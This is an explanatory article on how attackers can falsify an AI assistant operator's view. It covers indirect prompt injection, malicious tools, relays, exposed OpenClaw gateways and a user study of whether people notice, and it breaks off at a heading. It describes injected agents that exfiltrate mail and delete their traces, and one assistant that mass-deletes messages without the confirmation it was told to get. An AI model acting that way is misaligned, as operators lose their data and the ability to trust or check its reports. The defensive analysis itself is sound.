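# How a compromised AI assistant can change what its operator sees

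## What is an assistant's perception layer?

An AI assistant, or agent, is a program built on a language model that reads a person's messages and files, uses tools such as a mail account or web search, and reports back. The operator is the person who relies on the assistant and acts on what it shows. Operators hand over their mail, alerts and documents largely because they do not want to read all of it. The operator's view is what they read instead, such as a digest, an answer or a ranked list. The sources are the originals as they were sent or stored.

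An assistant's perception layer is everything between its sources and the operator's screen, from the software that reads the inputs to the display of the answer. A fault or an attacker anywhere in this layer can make what the operator sees differ from the sources, and an operator who looks only at the screen has nothing to compare it with.

### The route of one message

In an invented case, an operator keeps the books for a small building firm. At 02:14 someone changes the account number that the firm's online banking holds for a supplier, Harrow Timber, and the bank emails a warning. By 07:00 the mailbox holds 40 new messages. The assistant condenses them into a five-line digest, which the operator reads on a phone before approving the day's payments, including one to Harrow Timber.

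The first steps in delivering the warning are old and well understood. *Email Architecture* (Crocker, 2009) traces internet mail back to a simple split between a user world, the programs in which people write and read messages, and a transfer world, the servers that carry them. In an example from the technical publisher O'Reilly, the sender's program passes the message to a transfer agent on a mail server, a delivery agent writes it into the message store (the mailbox), and the recipient opens the mailbox in a mail program. The bank's warning passes through two companies on the way, the bank's mail provider and the firm's. Without an assistant, the last step would be the mail program, which shows more or less what the mailbox contains.

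Mail goes through more steps when an assistant reads it for the operator. The assistant's reading software, which holds a login or access key for the mailbox, fetches the 40 messages from the firm's mail provider. An extractor, software that turns a file into the text a language model receives, strips the formatting from the bank's message and unpacks any attachments. The assistant then builds a request from the operator's standing instruction (summarise the night's mail, most important first), the text of the messages and perhaps some notes from its own memory. It sends the request to the model provider, the company whose machines run the model. On the way, the request may pass through a relay, a service that forwards traffic between an assistant and a model provider and can read it unencrypted. The model returns five lines of text, the assistant's software formats them, and an app on the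 operator's phone displays them.

So several parties stand between the mailbox and the bookkeeper: the assistant's developer, whoever wrote the extractor and any add-on tools, possibly the relay's owner, the model provider and the maker of the app. Mail is only one example. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines a system based on a language model as a set of components that can include a user interface, databases, programming interfaces and modules for processing input and output. It argues that a security assessment has to consider weaknesses in all of these components as well as in the model.

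Much of the research literature uses "perception" more narrowly. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes perception as the module that turns files, images and web pages into a structured form for the model, alongside separate modules for memory and action. Google DeepMind's classification of traps for agents, as reported in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, likewise lists hidden instructions under the agent's perception and puts misleading summaries in a separate class, aimed at the human behind the agent. The wider sense also covers what appears on the screen. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly using it this way when he warns that control of this layer lets an attacker manipulate what the human sees. The bookkeeper misses the bank's warning whether it is removed before it reaches the model or from the model's output.

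### Omission, alteration and fabrication

A view can differ from its sources by leaving a source out (omission), changing a source's content (alteration) or showing something that no source contains (fabrication). Here are a faithful version of the bookkeeper's digest and a version with each kind of manipulation.

| Line | Faithful | Omission | Alteration | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank: account number for Harrow Timber changed at 02:14. Call us if this was not you. | Client: can Tuesday's call move to Wednesday? | Bank: account details for Harrow Timber are up to date. Nothing to do. | Bank: account number for Harrow Timber changed at 02:14. Call us if this was not you. |
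| 2 | Client: can Tuesday's call move to Wednesday? | Payroll: two timesheets missing. | Client: can Tuesday's call move to Wednesday? | Harrow Timber: we have changed banks, please pay into the new account from today. |
| 3 | Payroll: two timesheets missing. | Courier: bricks arrive a day late. | Payroll: two timesheets missing. | Client: can Tuesday's call move to Wednesday? |
| 4 | Courier: bricks arrive a day late. | Landlord: lift inspection on Thursday. | Courier: bricks arrive a day late. | Payroll: two timesheets missing. |
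| 5 | Landlord: lift inspection on Thursday. | Trade fair: early booking ends on Friday. | Landlord: lift inspection on Thursday. | Courier: bricks arrive a day late. |

An omission becomes a manipulation when somebody other than the operator decides what to drop. In the omission column, every line is true and the digest still has five of them, because a trade fair reminder has taken the missing message's place. Counting lines therefore doesn't reveal the manipulation. Knowing that a message is missing isn't enough either, because the faithful digest also leaves out 35 of the 40 messages, as the operator asked.

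In alteration, the assistant still shows the bank's message but reverses its meaning. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which an assistant summarises a $500 invoice as a $50 one. Anyone who opens the original will see the difference, provided they use an independent path, meaning one that does not pass through the component they are checking. If they are checking the assistant, an ordinary mail program is enough. Asking the assistant to show the bank's original message is not an independent check, because the same software would produce the answer.

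The fabricated digest is perhaps the nastiest of the three because it leaves the bank's warning unchanged at the top and adds an invented message from Harrow Timber that explains the warning away. The digest has a fixed length, so the invented item also displaces a real one, the landlord's. A search of the mailbox would show that the Harrow Timber message doesn't exist, but the bookkeeper has little reason to search.

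The US standards institute NIST (2025) reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that researchers have made AI systems produce arbitrarily incorrect summaries, respond with information the attacker specified, and suppress or hide certain sources. These results correspond roughly to alteration, fabrication and omission.

All three terms compare the view with the sources, and the sources may be false. If a thief sends an email in Harrow Timber's name and the digest reports it accurately, the perception layer has worked properly, but the bookkeeper may still lose the money. The line between a false source and a faulty view can be hard to draw. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, points out that an adversary can distort an agent's beliefs by feeding it fabricated or selectively biased evidence, without any explicit instruction, and can also disrupt what the agent can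 retrieve. If the adversary plants ten false emails, the digest can still match the mailbox, whereas blocking retrieval of the bank's email produces an omission.

### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker who cannot change any of the software can still use indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in content the assistant reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, one of the other 39 messages might ask the assistant to skip anything from the bank. The model may comply, even though a person would find the request odd and ignore it.

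This happens because the operator's instruction and the text of all 40 messages reach the model together. According to NIST, generative models combine the data channel and the instruction channel, so anyone who controls a resource the system reads can steer the system without interacting with it directly. As a result, the agent cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from malicious ones embedded in untrusted data, a problem that *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls attribution confusion.

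Filtering out everything that looks like an instruction is hard because a sentence's wording alone doesn't show whether it is a legitimate command. Chang and colleagues imagine a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." This sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has told the assistant to carry out the document's instructions.

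Injected text can push an assistant into extra actions, such as paying an invoice that the operator only wanted summarised. Chang and colleagues separate this from "content-only manipulation", in which the assistant takes exactly the steps its user authorised and only the content changes. The $50 summary is an example, and an injection that produced any of the false digests above would be another. The assistant still fetches 40 messages, calls the model and displays five lines. Chang and colleagues note that checking which tools the assistant used, and in what order, cannot establish that the final response is correct.

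### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity concerns whether the view is true to the sources, while confidentiality concerns who else can read them. NIST separates the two when it classifies the goals of indirect prompt injection, and it includes availability, or whether the system works at all, as another category. Moia and colleagues label threats similarly.

The two can fail separately. An attacker who copies all 40 messages without changing them violates the bookkeeper's privacy but leaves the digest intact. An attacker whose injected sentence removes the bank's line from the digest may never see any of the firm's mail. The two failures also require different protections. Encryption between the assistant and the model provider keeps eavesdroppers out, but it doesn't stop an assistant from dropping a line after decrypting the answer. To detect that, the operator needs an integrity check,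 which tests whether information has changed or gone missing since it left its origin. Attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine is running, can show that the expected program handled the messages, but not that the program's summary was right.

Omission is closely related to loss of availability. Suppose the assistant fails to open 12 of the 40 messages. If the assistant reports this in the digest, the operator knows there is an outage to deal with, but if it doesn't, the failure becomes an omission.

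### Four positions an attacker may hold

An attacker inside the assistant controls the program itself or something it depends on, such as its settings, its memory, or an add-on tool. Getting there requires administrator credentials, a control page left open to the internet, or an operator who installs a malicious tool. *MalTool* (2026) describes malicious tools that insert crafted records into an agent's memory or knowledge base, or delete the files and database records it relies on. This position gives the attacker the widest reach, because all 40 messages and the finished digest pass through the assistant's own code.

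Someone who attacks by sending a message needs only the bookkeeper's email address. The sender sees neither the other messages nor the digest, and can influence them only through how the model interprets the text. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a mail system treats messages from outside the organisation as untrusted and messages from colleagues as trusted. An injected instruction sent from an internal account therefore escapes the restrictions on outsiders, which makes a colleague's stolen login more useful to an attacker than a new address.

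An attacker who writes a file has to get it to a place where the assistant will read it, such as a shared folder, an attachment or a public web page, and may never contact the operator. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) studies an attacker who only publishes web pages. This attacker cannot alter the search engine's ranking algorithm, controls no high-authority sites such as government domains or Wikipedia, and has no access to the agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), reasoning, memory or tool settings. Unlike a plain message, a file passes through an extractor, which may give the model text that a person looking at the page does not see. A sender who attaches a file controls both the message and the file.

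A relay on the path to the model can read everything that passes through it, because the assistant's encrypted connection ends there and a new one begins, whereas an eavesdropper on the network sees only encrypted traffic. The attacker must run the relay, break into it, or get the assistant's settings to point to it. The attacker can then change the 40 messages before the model reads them or the five lines after the model writes them. This requires no injected instruction or flaw in the model, and it leaves the mailbox unchanged.

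Claims about a defence make sense only relative to these positions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents within bounds, assumes that the agent's software, system prompt, tool implementations and model start out trustworthy. It also assumes that retrieved content arrives without tampering, and it excludes network attacks on the tools' endpoints. These assumptions are reasonable for studying senders and authors, but results obtained under them are not evidence about an attacker who has taken over the assistant or its relay.

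Attackers can also move from one position to another, for example from writing a file the assistant reads to influencing what it remembers. Chang and colleagues discuss a documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein led the assistant to store a malicious instruction in its memory, where it influenced later conversations.

### Manipulation and ordinary error

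Language models also make mistakes without an attacker's interference. A model might rank the bank's warning as routine and drop it, or misread it and report that all is well. The bookkeeper would then see the same digests as in the omission and alteration columns.

Krebs on Security recounts a larger-scale case from February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, watched the open-source assistant OpenClaw start mass-deleting messages in her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. The article mentions no attacker. If a bank's warning had been among the deleted messages, it would have been missing from the next digest, just as if a thief had removed it.

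An attack differs from an ordinary error in its cause, and the evidence for that is mostly outside the operator's view: an instruction buried in one of the other messages, a tool nobody remembers installing, or a mismatch between what the assistant sent and what the model provider received. Running the digest again is a weak test because either an error or the effect of an attack may vanish on the second run. An agent's response to the same injected text can vary from run to run. For that reason, Chang and colleagues classify an attack by what it was designed to cause and want observed outcomes reported separately, so the message with the injected sentence counts as an attack even when the model doesn't act on it.

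The choice of message can hint at the cause, because a thief would target the bank's warning on the day of a payment, while errors should be spread more widely. But one bad digest is too little evidence to establish a pattern, and a model that regularly treats automated bank notices as clutter could produce results much like a thief's. In either case, the right first step is for the bookkeeper to open the mailbox without the assistant and phone the bank. The search for a cause can wait until the payment is on hold.

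## Why is the operator's view a valuable target, and do people notice when it is false?

The bookkeeper will hold the payment and phone the bank only if something in the digest looks wrong. If nothing does, the thief gets the money with the bookkeeper's approval. Attackers falsified operators' screens for similar reasons long before AI assistants existed. A few experiments have measured how often people notice when an assistant misleads them. They usually didn't, although the main figure from the largest experiment is less reliable than it looks.

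### What an attacker gains

Many organisations let software prepare an action and then ask a person to approve it. The approver's screen is worth attacking because the resulting approval is genuine. The bookkeeper logs in with the right password, and the bank sees a customer paying a regular supplier. Li and colleagues argue that no technical safeguard is fully reliable in the open settings where agents work, so the user is often the last line of defence. This is only partly true for payments, because banks run their own fraud checks. Those checks may still stop a payment after an attacker has fooled the bookkeeper, but the bookkeeper is the one who knows the most about Harrow Timber.

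Hiding a warning also gives the attacker time, until the operator gets a signal that the attacker doesn't control. For the bookkeeper, that might be a phone call from Harrow Timber a month later, asking why nobody has paid the invoice. How long a delay the attacker needs depends on the crime. For payment fraud, the hours between 02:14 and the morning's approvals are enough, but an attacker who is slowly sabotaging a machine has to keep its operators from noticing for months.

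An assistant that covers many channels makes the delay easier to get. A bank might send an email, a text message and an app notice, and a thief would once have had to suppress all three. If the bookkeeper now reads them all through one assistant, that assistant is a single point of failure. This mostly helps an attacker inside the assistant or on the relay, since someone who can only send an email has to rely on the model to drop the bank's notice every time it appears. Covering many channels also makes the deception harder to keep consistent, because if the bookkeeper asks what the bank has sent this week, the answer has to agree with the morning's digest.

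The remaining reason is that an omission leaves nothing on the screen to question. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting omissions in summaries, notes that a reader can check a false claim because it appears in the text, while a missing fact does not. There is good evidence that language models often miss omissions when they check other models' work. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight ways of using a model to check AI-written clinical notes against the consultation transcript. They built pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the checker scored the flawed note lower, where guessing would give 0.5. The checkers reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

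The evidence about people is more mixed. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians caught planted omissions at roughly the same rate as outright errors, though that rate may have been low for both. The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises what appears to be the same experiment, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately.

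Those physicians had the patient's message in front of them, so they could see what a reply had left out, whereas the bookkeeper has only the digest. Omissions are probably hard to notice mainly because there is nothing to compare the view with. The same review reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who took part in a consultation can also check the note against their memory of it, but the bookkeeper has no memory of an email they never saw.

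### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that the security company Symantec reported on in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its code sat between the plant's sensors and the legitimate control program. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), the code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The control room screens showed normal operation, and the legitimate program ran on the same false values, so any software alarm that depended on them stayed silent. Threatpost reports that engineers believed enrichment was proceeding as designed while closed valves pushed the pressure up. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec, also describes a man-in-the-middle component in an early version of the worm.

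The case shows that a person and an alarm that rely on the same source amount to one check. It is less clear how much damage the false readings made possible. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010, which directly affected at least 11 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). By then the attackers had introduced a second version aimed at a different process control, so those losses don't measure what the replay achieved. The centrifuges were also unreliable. Officials close to the UN's nuclear agency said failure rates could reach ten percent a year, so engineers would have had an innocent explanation for a good deal of breakage.

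Replaying old readings works because a steady process looks much the same from one minute to the next. Yesterday's digest would not fool the bookkeeper today, but a language model can write a new, plausible one each morning that leaves out one item. An attacker also needs to know far less about a building firm's mailbox than Stuxnet's makers needed to know about one particular plant.

### Banking malware

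In 2009 the security company Finjan described URLZone, a program that infected bank customers' computers, stole from their accounts and hid the theft. CBS News reports that the program omitted the fraudulent transfer from the list of account activity and altered the displayed balance to what it would have been without the theft. Customers learned of the theft only when they used another computer or a cash machine, or when the bank refused a payment for lack of funds. The Register's *Next-gen Trojan rewrites bank statements* (2009) also says victims would find out at a branch or a cash machine.

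The gang took about 300,000 euros from German accounts in the 22 days that Finjan followed it, from 11 August to 1 September, according to eWeek's *Researchers Expose Sophisticated Banking Trojan Linked to Thefts*. The gang's server set the amount the malware took, to avoid arousing the bank's suspicion. Dark Reading's *Cyber Crime No Longer Smash and Grab* adds that the thieves kept the victim's balance positive for the same reason. They therefore had to get past two checks, the bank's monitoring and the customer's screen. They also got round one-time passwords by tricking customers into accepting the fraudulent transactions themselves.

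Krebs on Security (2011) reports a warning from the German federal police about a later scheme, in which malware fabricated a deposit. The malware told customers that they had received a large payment by mistake and that the bank had frozen their account until they returned it. It raised the displayed balance to match and offered a transfer form with the attacker's account details already filled in. This false screen persuaded customers to send the money themselves, whereas URLZone's hid a theft.

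In both schemes, only the infected computer showed false information, and a cash machine still showed the truth. An assistant that runs on a provider's servers can show the same false digest on the bookkeeper's phone, laptop and office computer, and the matching screens would seem to confirm it. To check the digest, the bookkeeper would have to open an ordinary mail program, the nearest equivalent to the cash machine.

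### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to approve a transfer, and used an outside product, Safe{Wallet}, to prepare and display transactions. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's machine and changed the interface's code. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports that Bybit's investigators and Safe agreed on that cause.

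The signers at Bybit thought they were approving a routine transfer. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all of them saw the correct address and URL, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. But CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* explains that the interface sent different data to the hardware devices that produced the signatures. Those signatures were valid, and they authorized a transaction that replaced the contract governing the wallet with a malicious one, which let the attackers empty the wallet.

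Bybit required several approvals so that one careless or dishonest person could not move the money. That protects against mistakes people make separately, but does little when everyone relies on the same false screen. Likewise, having two partners read the same digest before a payment would do little to protect a building firm if the digest were false.

The attackers also limited who could notice the attack. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the malicious code targeted specific Bybit wallets and did not affect other Safe customers, so nobody else saw a strange transaction and raised the alarm. An attacker who compromises an assistant gets this secrecy with almost no extra effort, because each operator's digest is already private.

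A transaction is easier to check than a digest because there is a correct way to display it. A signer with a trusted display, a screen the attacker cannot alter, could check what they were shown against that screen. A digest has no single correct version, so there is no exact way to check whether the assistant chose the five messages the bookkeeper would have wanted.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues measured how often people notice that an AI assistant has been compromised. They built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform on which participants do realistic office tasks with an AI agent while the researchers manipulate the agent in a controlled way. They recruited 303 people online and paid them 9 euros an hour for a session of about 40 minutes. Of these participants, 87% used AI systems frequently or every day, and 39% worked in IT or technical jobs.

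The researchers wrote nine scenarios and gave each participant a block of three. In one block, participants produced cover letters, chose a job candidate and planned a trip. Hidden text inflated a candidate's qualifications, and a manipulated tool description led the travel agent to add $10 to a competitor's fare. Another block, meant for people with relevant backgrounds, covered a medical report, an assessment of a programmer's code and advice on a software library. In the medical task, a tampered questionnaire produced a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed. The third block covered web search, email, and booking appointments and travel. The email agent read a malicious email, collected personal details from other messages and sent them to the attacker, then deleted the malicious email and its own reply.

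Not all of these scenarios involve a false view in the strict sense. For example, the appointments agent copied information about a patient's heart surgery into a flight booking, which is mainly a breach of confidentiality. But in most of the scenarios, a participant who trusted the agent's account of its work would have been misled.

Each participant saw one of three warnings. The static notice appeared once at the start, much like a cookie banner. The persistent reminder put a small icon and a warning beside every answer. The interrupting alert appeared when there was suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge the alert before continuing. The main measure was whether people answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked if they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Participants who noticed something then described it, so the researchers could judge whether they had identified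 the attack.

| Warning | People, per the methods | People, per the results | Noticed something | IT professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 101 | 183 | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 103 | 60 | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The 8.6% in the paper's abstract describes only the people who saw the weakest warning. It also seems to be a share of tasks, although the paper presents it as a share of participants. If the 183 people in that group did three tasks each, 8.6% of their 549 tasks is 47. Applying the other two groups' rates to their 180 tasks each gives 36 and 45. The total is 128 of 909 tasks, or 14.1%, which matches the overall rate the paper reports. A separate table counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, so it would be wrong to conclude that more than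 nine people in ten never suspected anything.

The same arithmetic shows a more serious problem, which is that the published results don't match the group sizes in the methods section. That section describes random assignment to balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99, which would give an overall rate of nearly 18%, so the results must rest on groups of 183, 60 and 60. In effect, 82 people have moved from the groups given the two stronger warnings to the group given the static notice, and the paper doesn't explain why. It could be a clerical error in the methods section. But if the researchers regrouped people after the experiment, for instance because some never noticed the reminder they were given, then the groups are no longer random and comparing them gives much weaker evidence about the warnings' effects. The difference between 47 of 549 and 45 of 180 is too large to be chance, but it is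 less certain that the warnings caused it.

### Did people know what was wrong?

Far fewer participants could describe the attack. The rate was 2.7% with the static notice (15 of 549 tasks) and 17.2% with the interrupting alert (31 of 180 tasks). The paper's introduction and conclusion present 2.7% as the share of users who correctly identified an attack, but its discussion of warnings calls it a perception rate. Identification must be right, because the perception rates for those two groups are 8.6% and 25.0%.

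In the mail scenario, the one closest to the bookkeeper's work, 9.3% of participants noticed something with the static notice and 15% with the interrupting alert. Detection rose much more in other scenarios, from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web search. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. The manipulated cover letter contained an odd spelling that a reader could spot at a glance, whereas checking whether an email is authentic takes work. This explanation is plausible and suggests that an alert should take the operator straight to the original message. The samples are small, though. If the 60 people with the interrupting alert were spread evenly over the three blocks, about 20 of them did the mail task, and 15% of 20 is three people.

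The alerts may also have made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting manipulation. Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure false alarms. If people who see interrupting alerts would also report something odd in 20% of clean tasks, then 25% on manipulated tasks would be a poor result. About two thirds of the reports under the interrupting alert described the attack correctly, against about a third under the static notice, which is some evidence that people did more than grow suspicious. But an alert that appears exactly when the output is suspicious gives participants a strong hint about where to look. A real product would need a detector to trigger the alert, and the detector would sometimes miss attacks and sometimes raise false alarms.

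There was also no group without a warning, so even the 8.6% is not a true baseline. That may matter little, because only 24% of people who got the static notice confirmed that they had noticed it. A no-warning group is feasible, since *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) was designed to compare people who talk to a manipulative chatbot with and without notices about its tactics. HAT-Lab did not include people working without an agent, who might have missed some of the same problems. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment on manipulative websites, allowed that comparison by having each participant do eight tasks alone and eight while supervising an agent.

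The questionnaire may have raised the figures. In the published sample, a participant says whether anything seemed unusual, and two questions later learns that one of the cover letters contained manipulated content. Anyone who read this before answering about their other tasks would have had good reason to be suspicious. The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the figures, since a real bookkeeper has more to lose than an online participant in an invented job, but has also seen months of accurate digests.

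### Experts, confidence and trust

IT professionals noticed less than everyone else under all three warnings. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's output and take the process behind it for granted. In the scenario where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others.

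The paper gives no significance test for this comparison. Professionals noticed something in 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%) and everyone else in 84 of 552 (15.2%), according to counts reconstructed from the published percentages. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.2, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Even that test tends to overstate the evidence for a difference, because it treats three tasks by one person as independent. The results support the more modest conclusion that technical experience did not visibly protect people.

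Confidence didn't help participants notice attacks either. Before the tasks, about three quarters said they were confident that they could spot problems with AI, and a similar share said they often checked its output. Those with high confidence noticed attacks in 8.0% of tasks, and those with lower confidence in 8.9%. People who distrusted the output during a task noticed attacks much more often, in 23.2% of tasks against 7.0% for the others. This difference may not mean that scepticism helps, because the questionnaire asked about trust after the task, when anyone who had seen something strange would naturally report less of it.

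Li and colleagues found that participants who missed the attack often trusted AI systems more at the end than at the beginning, especially with the persistent reminder and the interrupting alert. Some took the warnings as a sign of a well-made product, and one said that an alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People who missed the attack despite interrupting alerts also rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it, 4.59 against 3.96 out of 5. Some increase in trust is unsurprising, because as far as they could tell, the agent had just completed three tasks without trouble. But a warning that fails to expose an attack may leave the operator more trusting than before.

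### What other studies add

Nobody appears to have replicated HAT-Lab. The closest experiment from 2026 involved faulty work by a coding agent, without an attacker. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and in the other two passed the supplied checks despite a silent defect. According to the instructions, these checks covered only basic functionality.

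Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their success rate was higher than in HAT-Lab, probably because they had an easier task. They could read and run the code, and had to decide whether it met a written list of requirements. An operator would be in a similar position if they read the digest with the mailbox open beside it.

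In 65 of the 71 cases where people missed a defect, they had done more than run the required checks. In 23 of those 65, the extra check was only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. Asking an assistant whether its digest is complete is much like the latter. One task involved a billing program that ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would pass, but a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of a defect but misread it.

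Dissanayake and colleagues found that more experienced programmers did better, the opposite of HAT-Lab's result. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. This is weak evidence too, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The two results are compatible, because knowing Python helps someone see that a refund is missing from a calculation but is much less help in discovering that somebody tampered with a document the agent read an hour earlier.

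People also did better after feedback. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had fared, although practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure also seemed to help briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The last figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues describe it as suggestive.

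Some people may not realise that they are reading an AI's version. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 387 of about 2,000 participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether the search page had included an AI summary. The label was in small type, and the researchers suspect that for some readers the summary blended into the page. Similarly, a client who is forwarded the bookkeeper's digest may not know, as the bookkeeper does, that an AI wrote it.

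If alertness fades after one uneventful task, an operator who has read months of accurate digests will have very little left when a false one arrives. Two checks would not depend on anyone feeling suspicious. The operator could open a few randomly chosen originals every day, and a rule could require the bookkeeper to confirm any change of account details by phone before paying.

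## What can an attacker do from inside the assistant?

In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. On some, a stranger could read the assistant's stored passwords and give it orders. O'Reilly warned that an intruder could also filter and rewrite what the operator saw, although he did not demonstrate this. An attacker can also work through a malicious add-on, a browser extension or a false entry in the assistant's memory. These routes differ in what the attacker can change and where the operator could still find accurate information.

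### The exposed OpenClaw panels

According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the software engineer Peter Steinberger released the assistant as Clawdbot in November 2025 and renamed it Moltbot on 27 January. It became OpenClaw two days later, so early reports use all three names. It runs on the operator's own computer or rented server, so the operator is responsible for securing it.

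All of OpenClaw's traffic passes through a program called the gateway. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces a message's route. An adapter for each channel, such as Telegram or Slack, collects the message, checks the sender against a list of permitted people and passes the message to the gateway. The gateway sends it to the component that calls the model, and the reply returns the same way. Anyone who controls the gateway can therefore reach both incoming messages and outgoing replies. The gateway also forwards the model's commands to the operator's computer and keeps the queue of commands awaiting approval.

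The gateway gave connections from its own machine special trust. This became unsafe if the operator put a reverse proxy (software that passes requests from the internet to a program behind it) in front of the gateway on the same machine. Pillar Security's *Caught in the Wild* explains that unless the operator had configured which proxies to trust, the gateway treated the proxy's address as the visitor's. Every visitor therefore appeared to be connecting from the gateway's own machine.

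MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks known as ATLAS, describes O'Reilly's work in case AML.CS0048. He searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for the title of the control page. Some of the hundreds of results had no authentication, and he showed that the proxy fault let him bypass the login on others. O'Reilly's own account is a post on X titled "hacking clawdbot and eating lobster souls".

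Not all of those panels were open to outsiders. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* warns that people use "exposed" to mean different things, including merely that a page is reachable at a public address. Neither O'Reilly's search nor the press reports establish how many panels an outsider could have controlled.

### What O'Reilly demonstrated

O'Reilly read the configuration files of several assistants, which held credentials in plain text. MITRE lists keys for the model provider Anthropic, Telegram bot tokens, Slack credentials and links for pairing a device with a Signal account. He also got an assistant to reveal its system prompt and run commands. In at least one case, he had full administrator rights inside the assistant's container, the walled-off environment where it ran.

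Krebs on Security quotes him as saying that an intruder could pull months of private messages and files, and could also "filter out certain messages" and "modify responses before they're displayed." MITRE lists copying message histories, impersonating the user and changing the chat history among the things he could have done. A responsible tester has good reason to stop before doing any of these to strangers, so the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence against his claim.

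The claim is technically plausible. Someone with administrator rights over the assistant's environment can replace the software there, including the gateway that handles every reply. A stolen Telegram bot token would also let its holder send the operator fabricated messages in the assistant's name. MITRE's suggestion that O'Reilly could have used the Anthropic keys to edit the chat history is less convincing, because those keys authorize calls to the model, while OpenClaw manages its session history itself. The control panel is a more likely route.

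Neither MITRE's account of the case nor Krebs on Security reports an intruder filtering or rewriting an OpenClaw operator's messages. O'Reilly's warning remains an inference from the access he had. The absence of reports is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because the victim of a successful manipulation would have little reason to report anything.

### What the project has fixed

The developers fixed the proxy fault after O'Reilly reported it. The gateway no longer treats a connection as local if it comes through a proxy that the operator hasn't listed as trusted. Pillar Security ran a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks, and found that attackers were still probing for installations without the fix.

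Another flaw affected panels that were never on the internet. The security company DepthFirst showed that if an operator clicked a malicious link, code in the operator's browser could steal the gateway's login token and connect to the gateway from inside the machine. The attacker could then turn off the requirement for user confirmation and run commands outside the container. Conscia, a security company, says version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

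Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, according to Suwansathit and colleagues. The gateway's connection interface accounted for 121 of them, more than any other part of the system. Of those 121, 7 were critical and 47 were high-severity. The total partly reflects how many people were looking, since OpenClaw had become famous within weeks and its first 73 advisories came from one coordinated audit. It does not measure how often anyone exploited the flaws.

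### Malicious add-ons

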